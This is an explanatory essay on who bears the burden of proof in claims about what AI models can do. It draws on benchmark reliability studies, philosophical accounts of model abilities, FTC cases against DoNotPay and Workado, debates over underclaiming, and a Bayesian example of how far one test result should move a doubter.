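# The burden of proof in claims about AI capabilities

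## What is being claimed when a model is said to have an ability?

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model, or a system built on one, can or cannot do something. Companies make such claims when they release a model, critics dispute them, and governments and customers act on them. The evidence comes from exams, simulated office work and, increasingly, unsolved problems in mathematics, and people often disagree about what it shows. Some of that disagreement is about the burden of proof, which is the duty to support a claim. Whoever has that duty loses the argument if no adequate evidence appears. Each claim has its own burden of proof, and an everyday sentence about AI is usually vague enough to be read as several different claims.

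The sentence "this model can do research mathematics" can mean that the model has produced a new proof at least once, that it does so reliably, that it does so without help, or that a mathematician can do so by using it. Someone who denies the sentence may mean that the model cannot produce a new proof at all, or only that it usually fails. Evidence that settles one of these claims can leave the others unsettled.

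### Once, reliably, alone, or in someone's hands

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, presented ten results from an unreleased model, each of which solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. A correct proof stays correct however many failures lie behind it, so for the claim that the model did this, the proofs are enough. For a claim about reliability the failures matter. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but gave no count of the problems on which it had spent $2,000 and got nothing. Ten successes in ten attempts and ten in a thousand would have produced the same announcement. (In the latter case each success would really have cost up to $200,000.)

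Measuring reliability requires repeating the task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. A program then checked whether the company's database had all the required changes and no others. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, succeeded in 51.70% of single attempts. It succeeded at least once in 20 tries on 89.35% of the tasks, and all 20 times on 10.93%. Any of these figures could be reported as the share of tasks the model "can do". The choice of measure also affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5 beat Kimi-K3 by 9 percentage points on single attempts (66.50% against 57.37%) and by 30 points on succeeding every time (47.53% against 17.60%).

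Researchers have not agreed on which of these numbers is the capability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a generous definition, which counts a task as within an agent's capability if the agent succeeds at least once in many runs. If $c$ of an agent's $n$ runs on a task are correct, the chance that $k$ of those runs, drawn at random, include at least one correct one is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$. With one success in 20 runs, that is 5% for $k = 1$ and 100% for $k = 20$. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead requires the probability of success to clear a threshold, to exclude "lucky guesses". Which definition is more useful probably depends on how much harm a failure does. Nineteen bad proofs do little harm to a mathematician who can check them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, but 19 bad changes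 to bookings would do much more harm to a hotel that lets an agent make them unsupervised.

Whether a model can do something on its own depends on what counts as help. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students, get pen and paper and four and a half hours on each of two days. The AI systems that reached gold-medal scores in 2025 worked under different conditions. Such models often generate many solutions and pick the best, which Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* compared to several students working separately and submitting only their best answer. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that his organization could not verify how much computing the companies had used or whether any humans had been involved. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) accepted the scores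 but found mostly a gain in reliability and no sign of a new ability, since five of that year's six problems were easy or of medium difficulty and the systems failed the hard one.

Research mathematics has the same problem. First Proof is a set of ten questions whose answers mathematicians had found but never published. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, OpenAI's early attempts at it involved human prompting that broke the rules, and the company later said that a simple prompting strategy would now be enough. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) notes that wherever humans supervised the work, a skeptic can still say that humans made the discovery with AI as a tool. Even the highest level of autonomy in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, leaves room for this objection, because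 a human still supplies the idea, outlines the plan and corrects the course along the way.

A claim that a person can do something using a model is different from a claim that the model can do it. According to OpenAI's March 2026 profile *Terence Tao*, the mathematician uses ChatGPT to generate images and code for his research, including a paper on the prime factors of consecutive integers. This is evidence about what Tao and ChatGPT can do together. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) distinguish "the model is able to do it" from "a user is able to do it using the model", because either can be true without the other. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model can't create it itself.

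Claims that a model lacks an ability vary in strength as much as claims that it has one. *Line Goes Up?* (2025), a skeptical paper, denied that the models of its day had "robust competence" in many language and reasoning tasks, but a model can lack robust competence in a task and still succeed at it many times. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, propose sorting claims by whether they call a capability completely absent, partially present or robustly present. Under this scheme, both sides are right in some public disputes, because the developer has shown that the model has at least some of the ability and the critic has shown that the ability is not robust.

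### The model and the system around it

Most current claims concern large language models. The core of such a model is a mathematical function, fixed by the model's architecture and by billions of numbers, called parameters, that training produced. The function takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for every token that could come next. To generate text, a separate procedure must use the scores to pick a token, add it to the list and run the function again.

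A prompt is the text given to a model. The same question can be worded as many different prompts ("What is 23 + 34?", "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"), and a model may do better with one than with another. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare models. Benchmark scores are usually published under a model's name, but they also depend on the prompt and harness used.

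The software a model runs in, called a harness, can greatly affect its score. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 23.2% of software-repair tasks in a harness called SWE-agent and 38.8% in another called Agentless. The model matters too. In one version of SWE-agent, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. These models are old, but the problem remains. *Mingbird* (2026), a paper about a harness for small models, cites a study of 66 combinations of model and harness in which the rankings reversed. A claim that one model is better than another at a job may therefore hold only in some harnesses.

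The harness and the prompt sometimes seem to add to a model's abilities rather than only reveal them. Anwar and colleagues describe a model that can add, and that starts to multiply once a prompt fully explains how to multiply using addition. They think nobody has a principled way to tell whether the prompt brought out an ability or taught one, and they raise the same question about tools and outside checkers. Game theory has methods for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and one of these might divide the credit between a model and its harness, but which one is an open problem.

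Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model. They treat everything else, including the procedure for picking tokens, as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone takes an eye test. They admit that this is largely a convention, and suggest that whatever stays the same in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model. On their view, adding a very elaborate harness makes a new model. The distinction between a model and its background conditions matters for safety claims. Suppose that a company puts a perfect filter on a model's output, so that no harmful text reaches users. The system cannot produce harmful text for its users, but the model inside it still can, and anyone who obtained the model without the filter could use that ability.

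So anyone who makes a capability claim has to specify its subject. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what this involves: the system's name and version, where possible its architecture and parameters, whether it is a fine-tuned variant (one with extra training), how the testers accessed it, the settings, the tools, and the budget of queries or computing. A checkable version of the sentence about mathematics might be "This version of the model, with a Python interpreter, $2,000 of computing per problem and no human input after the opening prompt, proves at least a tenth of the statements on this list."

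### Performance and competence

Even a fully specified test records only what happened on that test. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a given occasion, from competence, which is what it can do under good conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this distinction to argue that neither a single success nor a single failure proves whether a system has a capacity. Its example is a false-belief test, which checks whether a system understands that other people can be mistaken. A model not yet trained as an assistant may fail because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it assigns a higher probability to the right ending of the test's story than to the wrong one. Answering in a set format is an auxiliary demand, something the test requires that is not part of the ability being tested.

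Engineers have built versions of this distinction into their working definitions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar test items. It treats a single failed item only as an observation, because ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that extracts the answer may have caused the failure. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average performance is well above a baseline and remains so when the wording changes slightly. It also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training.

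All of these definitions are based on the model's output, but one could look inside the model instead. *XCOMPS* (2025), a language benchmark, contrasts asking a model a question, comparing the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and reading the patterns of activity within its network, and treats the last as a direct measure of competence. That seems too strong, because a pattern that researchers can detect in the network may play no part in producing the answers. Anwar and colleagues discuss a more demanding idea, that a model can add if it contains a circuit that performs addition, whether or not that circuit is active on a given occasion. As of 2024, they judged the methods for finding such circuits too limited to rely on.

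### Harding and Sharadin's account

Harding and Sharadin ask what makes a sentence of the form "model M is able to do X" true. They start from a naive test in which the model is given one instance of X and is judged to have the ability if it succeeds and to lack it if it fails. Their stand-in for the model is Kevin, a man who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Under the naive test, he would be judged on a single vase.

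A system can give a right answer by guessing, so an account of ability needs a reliability requirement. A hypothetical program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, shows why. For any answer a language model has given, UNIFORM has a tiny chance of giving the same one. If one success were enough to show an ability, UNIFORM would be able to do nearly everything. The reliability required depends on the ability, and for one like producing hate speech, a single case may be a concern.

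An expert might fail at a task because the room is dark or their mind is elsewhere, yet still have the expertise, so an account of ability has to distinguish competence from performance. Combining competence with reliability gives what Harding and Sharadin take to be the working definition among machine learning researchers: a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X.

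They think this definition is too broad. Kevin could sort every vase correctly because he has seen them all before, labels included. Or he could be sorting them by wear, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Either way, he would be reliably right without being able to detect forgeries, so they require that success not be a coincidence. Both happen with models. They cite research showing that BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of logical inference largely by using crude shortcuts, such as assuming that a conclusion follows if it shares enough words with the premises. They also cite evidence that GPT-4 had memorized much of a standard dataset on cause and effect, a case of contamination (test material in the training data).

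Their remedy adapts an old idea in philosophy, going back at least to G. E. Moore early in the twentieth century, that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. They call their version the conditional analysis of model abilities. A model is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing X. As shorthand, they say that the model "tries" to do X, without implying will or desire. Saying that a model tries to add means that "it is adding" predicts its outputs, across changed circumstances, better than "it is repeating a number" or "it is answering at random".

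An experimenter can test whether a model is trying to do a task. On one behavioral test, an output counts as directed at X if it changes when someone changes the part of the input that matters for X, and stays the same when someone changes only what does not matter. For example, a model that answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57 by adding should give a different answer when 24 replaces 23, and should still give 57 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the answer to the original question is still correct, but it stays at 57 when 24 replaces 23. The model was therefore not trying to add, and its correct answer is no evidence that it can. A model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 may also answer 57 by luck, but it fails the second half of the test, because merely writing "plus" for the plus sign is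 likely to produce a different number.

To evaluate a model this way, the experimenter runs many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards every output that fails the test for trying, and measures how often the rest are right. If they are reliably right under some set of conditions, the model has the ability. Discarding the non-attempts keeps refusals from counting as failures. Companies use human ratings to train models to decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries and barely changes what it can do, which would explain why a clever prompt so often brings the behavior back. The account also implies that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best, because identical prompts may handicap one model more than another.

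An ability can also be limited to a particular setting. Kevin, who memorized a set of vases, could earn a living at an auction house that sold only those vases. Likewise, a model that has memorized its answers lacks the general ability but has a specific one in a setting where no new questions come up.

In the behavioral test, the changes to the numbers must alter the right answer (24 + 33 is also 57), and it is not enough for the output to change. A model that multiplied the two numbers would also give a new answer when 24 replaced 23, and the same answer when the wording changed. The size of the change distinguishes adding from multiplying, since the answer rises by 1 in the first case and by 34 in the second. Harding and Sharadin say that the experimenter must find changes for which the rival explanations predict different outputs, but the two conditions of the test, as they state them,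 do not guarantee this.

They acknowledge other limits. No behavioral test can distinguish two abilities that would produce the same behavior under all conditions, and they suspect that "genuine" understanding of language and sensitivity to which words occur together are such a pair. Some tasks have no irrelevant part of the input to vary. In translation, for example, almost any rewording changes what the model has to translate. It can also be unclear how much a question must be reworded to be different enough from a memorized one. If a model tries on only a few questions, its record on those few provides little evidence of whether it has the ability. And because the workings of models are so opaque, behavior may never settle which explanation of an output is best, in which case researchers would have to look inside the network.

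A harder case would be a model with perfect safety training, which would never try to produce hate speech under any prompt. We would want to say that it had lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of it. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible fix without committing to it. It requires that some action the model is actually likely to take would amount to success.

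Because the definition requires only "some set of background conditions", a single set in which the model reliably succeeds when it tries is enough to show that it has an ability. Showing that it lacks the ability would require ruling out every set of conditions, and an actual evaluation covers only a few.

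## Should an ability be presumed absent until it is shown?

For many models and tasks, nobody has yet shown whether the model has the ability. A common view is that people should presume the model can't do the task until evidence shows that it can. The arguments for this presumption are fairly good if it is a rule about what people may claim in public, but much weaker if it is a rule about what they should believe.

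### What a burden of proof does

Courts have worked out the idea of a burden of proof in the most detail. In a lawsuit, the side with the burden must usually produce enough evidence for the court to consider the claim (the burden of production) and convince the judge or jury that the claim is true (the burden of persuasion). The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. In most American civil cases, the evidence must show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If the evidence falls short of the standard, the side with the burden loses, even if the other side offers no evidence.

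Courts need a default because they have to reach a verdict, but a claim that fails for lack of proof may still be true. A jury may acquit someone of assault, and a civil court may later order the same person to pay damages for it, without either making a mistake, because they apply different standards of proof. The argument from ignorance is the fallacy of concluding that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. People commit it about AI when they conclude that a model can't do an accountant's job because nobody has shown that it can, or that it can because nobody has shown that it can't.

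A lack of evidence can count against a claim when people have tried to find some. If fifty skilled teams each spent a month trying to get a model to play decent chess and all of them failed, that would be a good reason to doubt that it could. If nobody had tried, the lack of successes would mean almost nothing. "There is no evidence that the model can do this" is true in both situations, so it is worth asking which one the speaker means.

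Outside a courtroom, no judge assigns the burden of proof, and people often spend an argument trying to shift it to each other, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "burden tennis". The usual rule is that whoever makes a claim has to support it. This rule alone does not favor absence, because "the model can't do long division" is as much a claim as "the model can". Being negative does not exempt a claim from the rule, since negative claims can be supported too. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, and an X-ray can show that an arm is not broken. Someone with no evidence either way can say that they don't know, and they would need a further argument to presume that the ability is absent.

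### The case for presuming absence

One argument for presuming an ability absent is that the developer holds most of the evidence. It has the model, the test logs and the number of failed attempts, while outsiders have only what it chooses to publish. When OpenAI announced ten solved problems without saying how many others it had tried, only OpenAI could supply that number. The developer can therefore meet the burden of proof most easily, and bearing it gives the developer a reason to publish its failures.

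In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) describes communication as a joint activity in which people use language to work out what others mean. In her account, readers do this even when the author isn't there to ask, by projecting a model of the author's mind onto the text. This habit works well when a person wrote the text, but readers also apply it to text from a language model, so fluent output can give the impression of a mind whether or not there is one.

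Bender puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls a product or a piece of research "AI". She argues that they should have to make clear why it isn't "slop", because the label covers both protein-folding models, which biologists have found useful, and chatbots, which she thinks gain undeserved credit from the association. She suggests that audiences ask what the system's input and output are, whether the input contains enough information to produce an accurate output, how the developer validated the system, and who benefits if everyone assumes that it is accurate.

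The habit Bender describes is a good reason to distrust the impression a chatbot makes in conversation, but a weaker reason to doubt results that don't depend on anyone's impression. In Li and colleagues' simulated hotel bookings, for instance, a program scored the model, so nobody had to judge whether it had seemed to understand the customer.

Bender also has an argument that, if it works, makes a presumption unnecessary. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they take to be a relation between words and something outside language. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, calls this "axiomatic rejection" and contrasts it with the "duck test", on which a model that behaves as if it understands does understand. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's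 argument thinks it settles the matter without test results. The computer scientist Samuel Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts the argument for some definitions of "meaning" but points out that it doesn't predict how well a model will do on tasks that take place entirely in language. Under such a definition, even an excellent translation program would be working without meaning.

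A different argument relies on the record of AI products. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that "deployed AI systems often do not work" and that policy debates mostly assume they do, which it calls the functionality assumption. The paper finds this assumption in ethics guidelines and in audits of hiring software. Few of the guidelines mention that a system might fail to do what its seller says, and the audits usually check whether the software selects enough people from protected groups but rarely whether it can pick good employees. Even critics share the assumption when they warn of harms that could arise only if the technology worked very well.

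Raji and colleagues sorted 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 by cause. Some systems were given tasks that no system could do, such as inferring from a person's face whether they are a criminal. Others worked until they met conditions their designers hadn't planned for. A language model in Google's search engine, for example, could not handle the word "not", and answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do. In other cases the seller had exaggerated. ScaleFactor, a startup, said its AI could replace accountants, but according to former employees dozens of human accountants did most of the work. Microsoft announced in 2018 that its translations from Chinese to English were as accurate as human ones, but outside researchers soon found that this was not true when judges saw whole documents or compared the translations with those of experts.

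A British case shows what can happen when officials presume that a system works. In 2014 the BBC found that some foreign students in Britain had other people take their English exams. ETS, the company responsible for the exams, used voice recognition to look for more cheating. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable". The Home Office had no expertise to check these results, but it began canceling the visas of people with invalid tests. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, though only some of them did so by disproving the accusation. Because the government had taken the software's accuracy for granted, the students had to prove that it was wrong about them.

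The failures collected by Raji and colleagues make a strong case against presuming that a product works, but a weaker one for presuming that it doesn't. They picked out incidents in which a technology's failure had caused the reported harm. The collection can therefore show how systems fail, but not how often, because it leaves out those that worked. The record also goes out of date. In 2022, Raji and colleagues treated worries about language models flooding the internet with hyper-realistic text as credible, but wrote that they rested on "hyped narratives" about what the models could do. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4.5, with a suitable prompt, passed the original version of Alan Turing's test, where a judge converses with a person and a machine and has to say which is which.

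The last argument is Morgan's canon, a rule from animal psychology. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. He had watched his dog Tony learn to open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony used to push his head through the railings at various places, one day happened to lift the latch, and took weeks to do it without hesitation. A visitor who had not seen this might have concluded that Tony understood latches. Under the same rule, we should explain a language model's correct answer by memorization or word-matching, if we can, before crediting the model with reasoning. That would have been good advice for BERT, which used shortcuts on tests of logical inference.

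### What the law asks of a seller

US consumer law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the duty to support a claim. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and Raji and colleagues note that it does not have to show that a company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) reaffirmed that advertisers must have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim about a product before making it. It reasoned that such a claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, and that consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew the advertiser had none.

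How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on the claim. If an ad claims that "tests prove" something, the advertiser must have at least those tests. If an ad implies no particular level of support, the FTC considers, among other things, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable. For claims about health or safety, the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires scientific evidence. A company breaks the law if it makes a claim without a reasonable basis, even if the claim later turns out to be true, although the FTC may then decide that a case isn't worth bringing.

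DoNotPay, an online subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's complaint, announced in September 2024, the company had not tested whether its chatbot gave advice and wrote legal documents as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its work. That part of the complaint would still have applied if the documents had been excellent. The final order, approved 5–0 by the commissioners in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Under the order, DoNotPay also needs adequate proof before it can advertise its service as a match for a human lawyer. The ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

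Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was over 98% accurate on all types of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company had no competent and reliable evidence for this figure. In this case, there was also evidence that the claim was false. The underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, but customers were submitting text such as marketing copy. On non-academic AI-written text, the detector was correct about 53% of the time. Even good results on academic essays would not have supported a claim about every type of text.

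The FTC commissioners approved the final Workado order 3–0 on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The proposed version also required the company to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim, and was to last 20 years.

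Both orders still seem to be in force, although the government's attitude to AI cases has changed. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the FTC to review all its orders and try to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December the FTC canceled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service. But the Rytr case was about how customers might misuse a product, not whether the product could do what its ads said. The trade site Everything-PR, in a list last updated in October 2026, describes Rytr's order as canceled and the DoNotPay and Workado cases as settled. The FTC has also continued to bring cases about false claims. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 to settle allegations that they falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered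 marketing service called "Active Listening".

The legal requirement to have a reasonable basis for a claim applies to sellers. It doesn't apply to a professor who says in an interview that no chatbot could ever draft a contract. Limiting the rule to sellers seems sensible, since they profit from their claims and usually have the best access to evidence about their products. But neither reason makes it more likely that the chatbot can't draft the contract.

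### The case against

Bowman argues that researchers, in reacting against hype, often made unsupported claims of the opposite kind. He calls this "underclaiming", which means implying that the best current systems are much less capable than they are. He also objects to hype, and criticizes the same Microsoft translation claim that Raji and colleagues do.

Researchers have sometimes cited the failures of old models as if they were failures of new ones. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple program could cause reading-comprehension systems to make mistakes by adding distracting text to the passages. The best system scored 81 out of 100 on ordinary passages and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, had scored 69 on that altered set, cutting the error rate roughly in half. Even so, a prominent 2020 paper cited Jia and Liang's result as evidence about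 "current deep learning systems".

Bowman also looked at ten randomly chosen 2021 conference papers that analyzed language models. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT, from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. A reader who surveys the field will therefore compare the successes of the newest systems with the weaknesses of much older ones. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have analyzed with much the same methods, scored 96%. The sample is small, a similar check of a later conference found a median lag of two years, and careful analysis takes time. An old result becomes misleading only when someone cites it without naming the model.

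Bowman found another error in papers that cited low scores on adversarial test sets as evidence that models couldn't handle negation or didn't understand language. People build these test sets by looking for questions that a particular model gets wrong. If a test contains only such questions, the model scores zero, however good it is, so one can learn very little from a low score about how capable the model is overall. One could also build a test on which a careful person would score zero, since the "right" answer on many language tests is whatever most human judges chose, and careful people sometimes disagree with the majority.

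Bowman thinks that emphasizing the limitations of AI systems backfires, though some researchers may have hoped it would discourage companies from using harmful ones. A system can be useful to the company that runs it but harm other people, for example by screening job applications in a biased way. If researchers tell the company that its system doesn't understand language, but the company can see that the system does its job, the company has less reason to believe them about the bias. The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction, and Bowman offers no study of whether companies have reacted this way.

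Bowman also worried that people who underestimate current systems will be late to prepare for the effects of better ones. He expected those effects to arrive over "many years or decades". Five years after his paper, an OpenAI model was solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, so anyone who had taken the failures of 2018 as a guide would have had much less time to prepare than even he suggested.

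Philosophers of biology have raised a more general objection to Morgan's canon, which is usually defended as a correction for people's tendency to see human qualities in animals. People can also be prone to deny animals abilities they do have, a bias the primatologist Frans de Waal named "anthropodenial". Elliott Sober argued in 2005 that wrongly crediting an animal with an ability and wrongly denying it one are both mistakes, and that a default preference for one over the other doesn't make conclusions more accurate. On his view, the remedy for either bias is to test the competing explanations.

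Correcting for a bias without further testing requires knowing its size, as when someone subtracts two kilos because their bathroom scale reads two kilos too high. Nobody knows the size of the bias in judgments about AI, and people don't all err in the same direction. A person charmed by a chatbot and a researcher relying on three-year-old papers about BERT would need opposite corrections. Morgan's canon also assumes that faculties can be ranked from lower to higher, and it isn't obvious how to apply such a ranking to a machine. Recalling one document out of trillions of words would be an astonishing feat for a person, but we treat it as the more modest explanation of a language model's success.

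The philosopher Cameron Buckner pointed out in 2013 that the comparison with humans can be unfair too. He coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging animals against an exaggerated picture of what humans do, and he has since made the same criticism of comparisons between humans and neural networks. The remedy is to give people the same test. In a 2024 Turing test that Gilestro cites, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, but they took actual humans for humans only 67% of the time. Requiring the model to convince every judge would hold it to a standard that people don't meet.

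Gilestro thinks many arguments against machine intelligence set a standard no machine could meet. Critics fall into what he calls the mimicry trap when they concede that a system performs well, then dismiss the performance as imitation because of what the system is. His historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston. Her first book of poems, published in 1773, carried a statement by eighteen prominent citizens vouching that she had written it, which white poets did not need. Gilestro says the moral situations are not comparable and that he is pointing only to a shared error in reasoning.

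Gilestro proposes seven tests for detecting the trap, including asking critics what evidence would change their minds, whether they would apply the same standard to humans, and whether they have changed their criteria after a system met them. One of his targets is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as "agency without intelligence". Floridi takes intelligence to require working with meanings and holds that language models work only with the form of text. No performance could count against this view, since Floridi already grants that a model's output is often indistinguishable from a person's. Gilestro is right that this makes the view a matter of definition. The view also has little bearing on most capability claims, because a model could draft contracts, prove theorems and book hotels without having intelligence in Floridi's sense.

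Gilestro's criticism of people who worry about contamination is less convincing. He calls their objection unfalsifiable, because they can always say that a model saw the answer in training, and unfair, because nobody asks a mathematician to prove that they never saw a similar problem at school. But we do discount a student's exam result if we learn that they saw the questions beforehand. And he himself describes researchers who gave 700 open conjectures from a database of Paul Erdős's problems to a system based on Google's Gemini, got five seemingly new solutions that mathematicians verified, and searched the system's written reasoning for signs that it had retrieved them. They didn't claim to be certain, but a check like this can provide evidence for or against contamination, so the objection is unfalsifiable only if no such check could satisfy the critic.

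He also argues from size. Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download, takes up about 140 gigabytes, and its training text was roughly 30 to 100 times larger, so the model can't have stored it all and must have extracted general patterns. This is a good reply to the claim that the model only looks things up. It doesn't rule out memorization on a particular test, because a model that can't store everything may still have stored those questions.

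The same problem affects Gilestro's treatment of a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, in which language models matched experts' verdicts on unreliable news sites 85–97% of the time, while ordinary people did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues nevertheless warned of an "illusion of knowledge". Gilestro sees a double standard, and it does seem odd to call the better performance defective. But a model could agree with the experts only because it had read about the sites' reputations, and it might then do badly on a site too new to have one. How the model gets its answers matters because it affects which other answers will be right. Gilestro accepts that this is a fair question and proposes settling it by testing the model on new cases, as Sober would also recommend.

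### Claiming and believing

A rule for debate determines who must provide evidence and who loses if none appears. It can reasonably depend on things that have no bearing on the truth, such as who keeps the test logs or who profits from the claim. The FTC's rule is of this kind, as is Bender's demand that developers explain why their products aren't slop. The saying that claims made without evidence can be dismissed without evidence also makes sense as a rule for debate. It frees the audience from answering such claims, but it doesn't entitle them to assert the opposite.

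What a person should believe depends on all the evidence they have, including evidence that nobody in the debate has presented. If a company's last model solved 90% of a set of coding tasks, its successor can probably do most of them too, even if nobody has tested it yet, though the company shouldn't advertise a score for the new model until someone has. If a startup says its equally untested software can tell from a photograph whether someone will commit a crime, the software probably doesn't work, because a photograph doesn't contain that information. If we presumed every ability absent until it was shown, we would treat these two systems alike until they were tested. It seems better to start with a probability based on what we know about similar systems and tasks, and to adjust it as results come in.

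In a debate, critics as well as developers should have to support their claims. Neither should claim more than their evidence covers, whether that evidence is a developer's test of one model version on academic essays or a critic's reading about system failures in 2017. Developers may still have to do more of the work, since they usually have the logs.

People often have to act before they have enough evidence, and their actions need not match their beliefs. A hospital may refuse to buy an untested diagnostic tool, even if its doctors think it would probably work, because a mistake could injure patients and the seller could run a trial. When the ability itself would be dangerous, the same concern can reverse the default, so the developer has to show that its model lacks the ability.

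## How far should one result move a doubter?

Belief comes in degrees, even though a claim either meets its burden of proof or doesn't. Someone who doubts that a model can diagnose rare diseases may doubt it less after watching it diagnose one, but still not be convinced. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, specifies how much the belief should change. It applies to beliefs if we treat a probability as a degree of belief, an idea that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces to Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century.

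### Bayes' rule

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If $A$ is the claim that a model has an ability and $E$ is a test result, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not } A \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not } A)}$$

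The posterior odds (after the result) equal the prior odds (before it) times the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the result if the ability is present, divided by its probability if the ability is absent. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

*MQ Philosophy WIP* (Hughes, 2026), a seminar announcement, outlines a framework by the philosopher Raphaël Millière and the cognitive scientist Jennifer Hu that applies this rule to tests of people, animals and machines. A researcher using it has to work out how a subject with the ability might fail the test and how a subject without it might pass.

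Suppose a doubter thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can diagnose rare diseases. The model then passes an old exam whose answers may have been in its training data. Suppose also that a model with the ability would pass this exam 90% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time by remembering answers. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the doubter's estimate from 20% to about 27%.

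Suppose the model had instead passed a fresh exam, which doctors wrote last week and showed to nobody. A model with the ability would pass it 80% of the time and a model without it 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the estimate rises from 20% to about 67%. A capable model is less likely to pass the fresh exam than the old one, but the fresh exam provides better evidence because an incapable model would rarely pass it.

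Failing the old exam would lower the estimate to about 6%, and failing the fresh one would lower it to about 5%, so a failure on either should also lower a believer's confidence. But the doubter should expect the model to pass the old exam about two times in three, and they would learn very little from a pass. Millière and Hu's framework also covers choosing the next experiment by how much uncertainty it is expected to remove. By the usual mathematical measure of information, this doubter should expect to learn about five times as much from the fresh exam.

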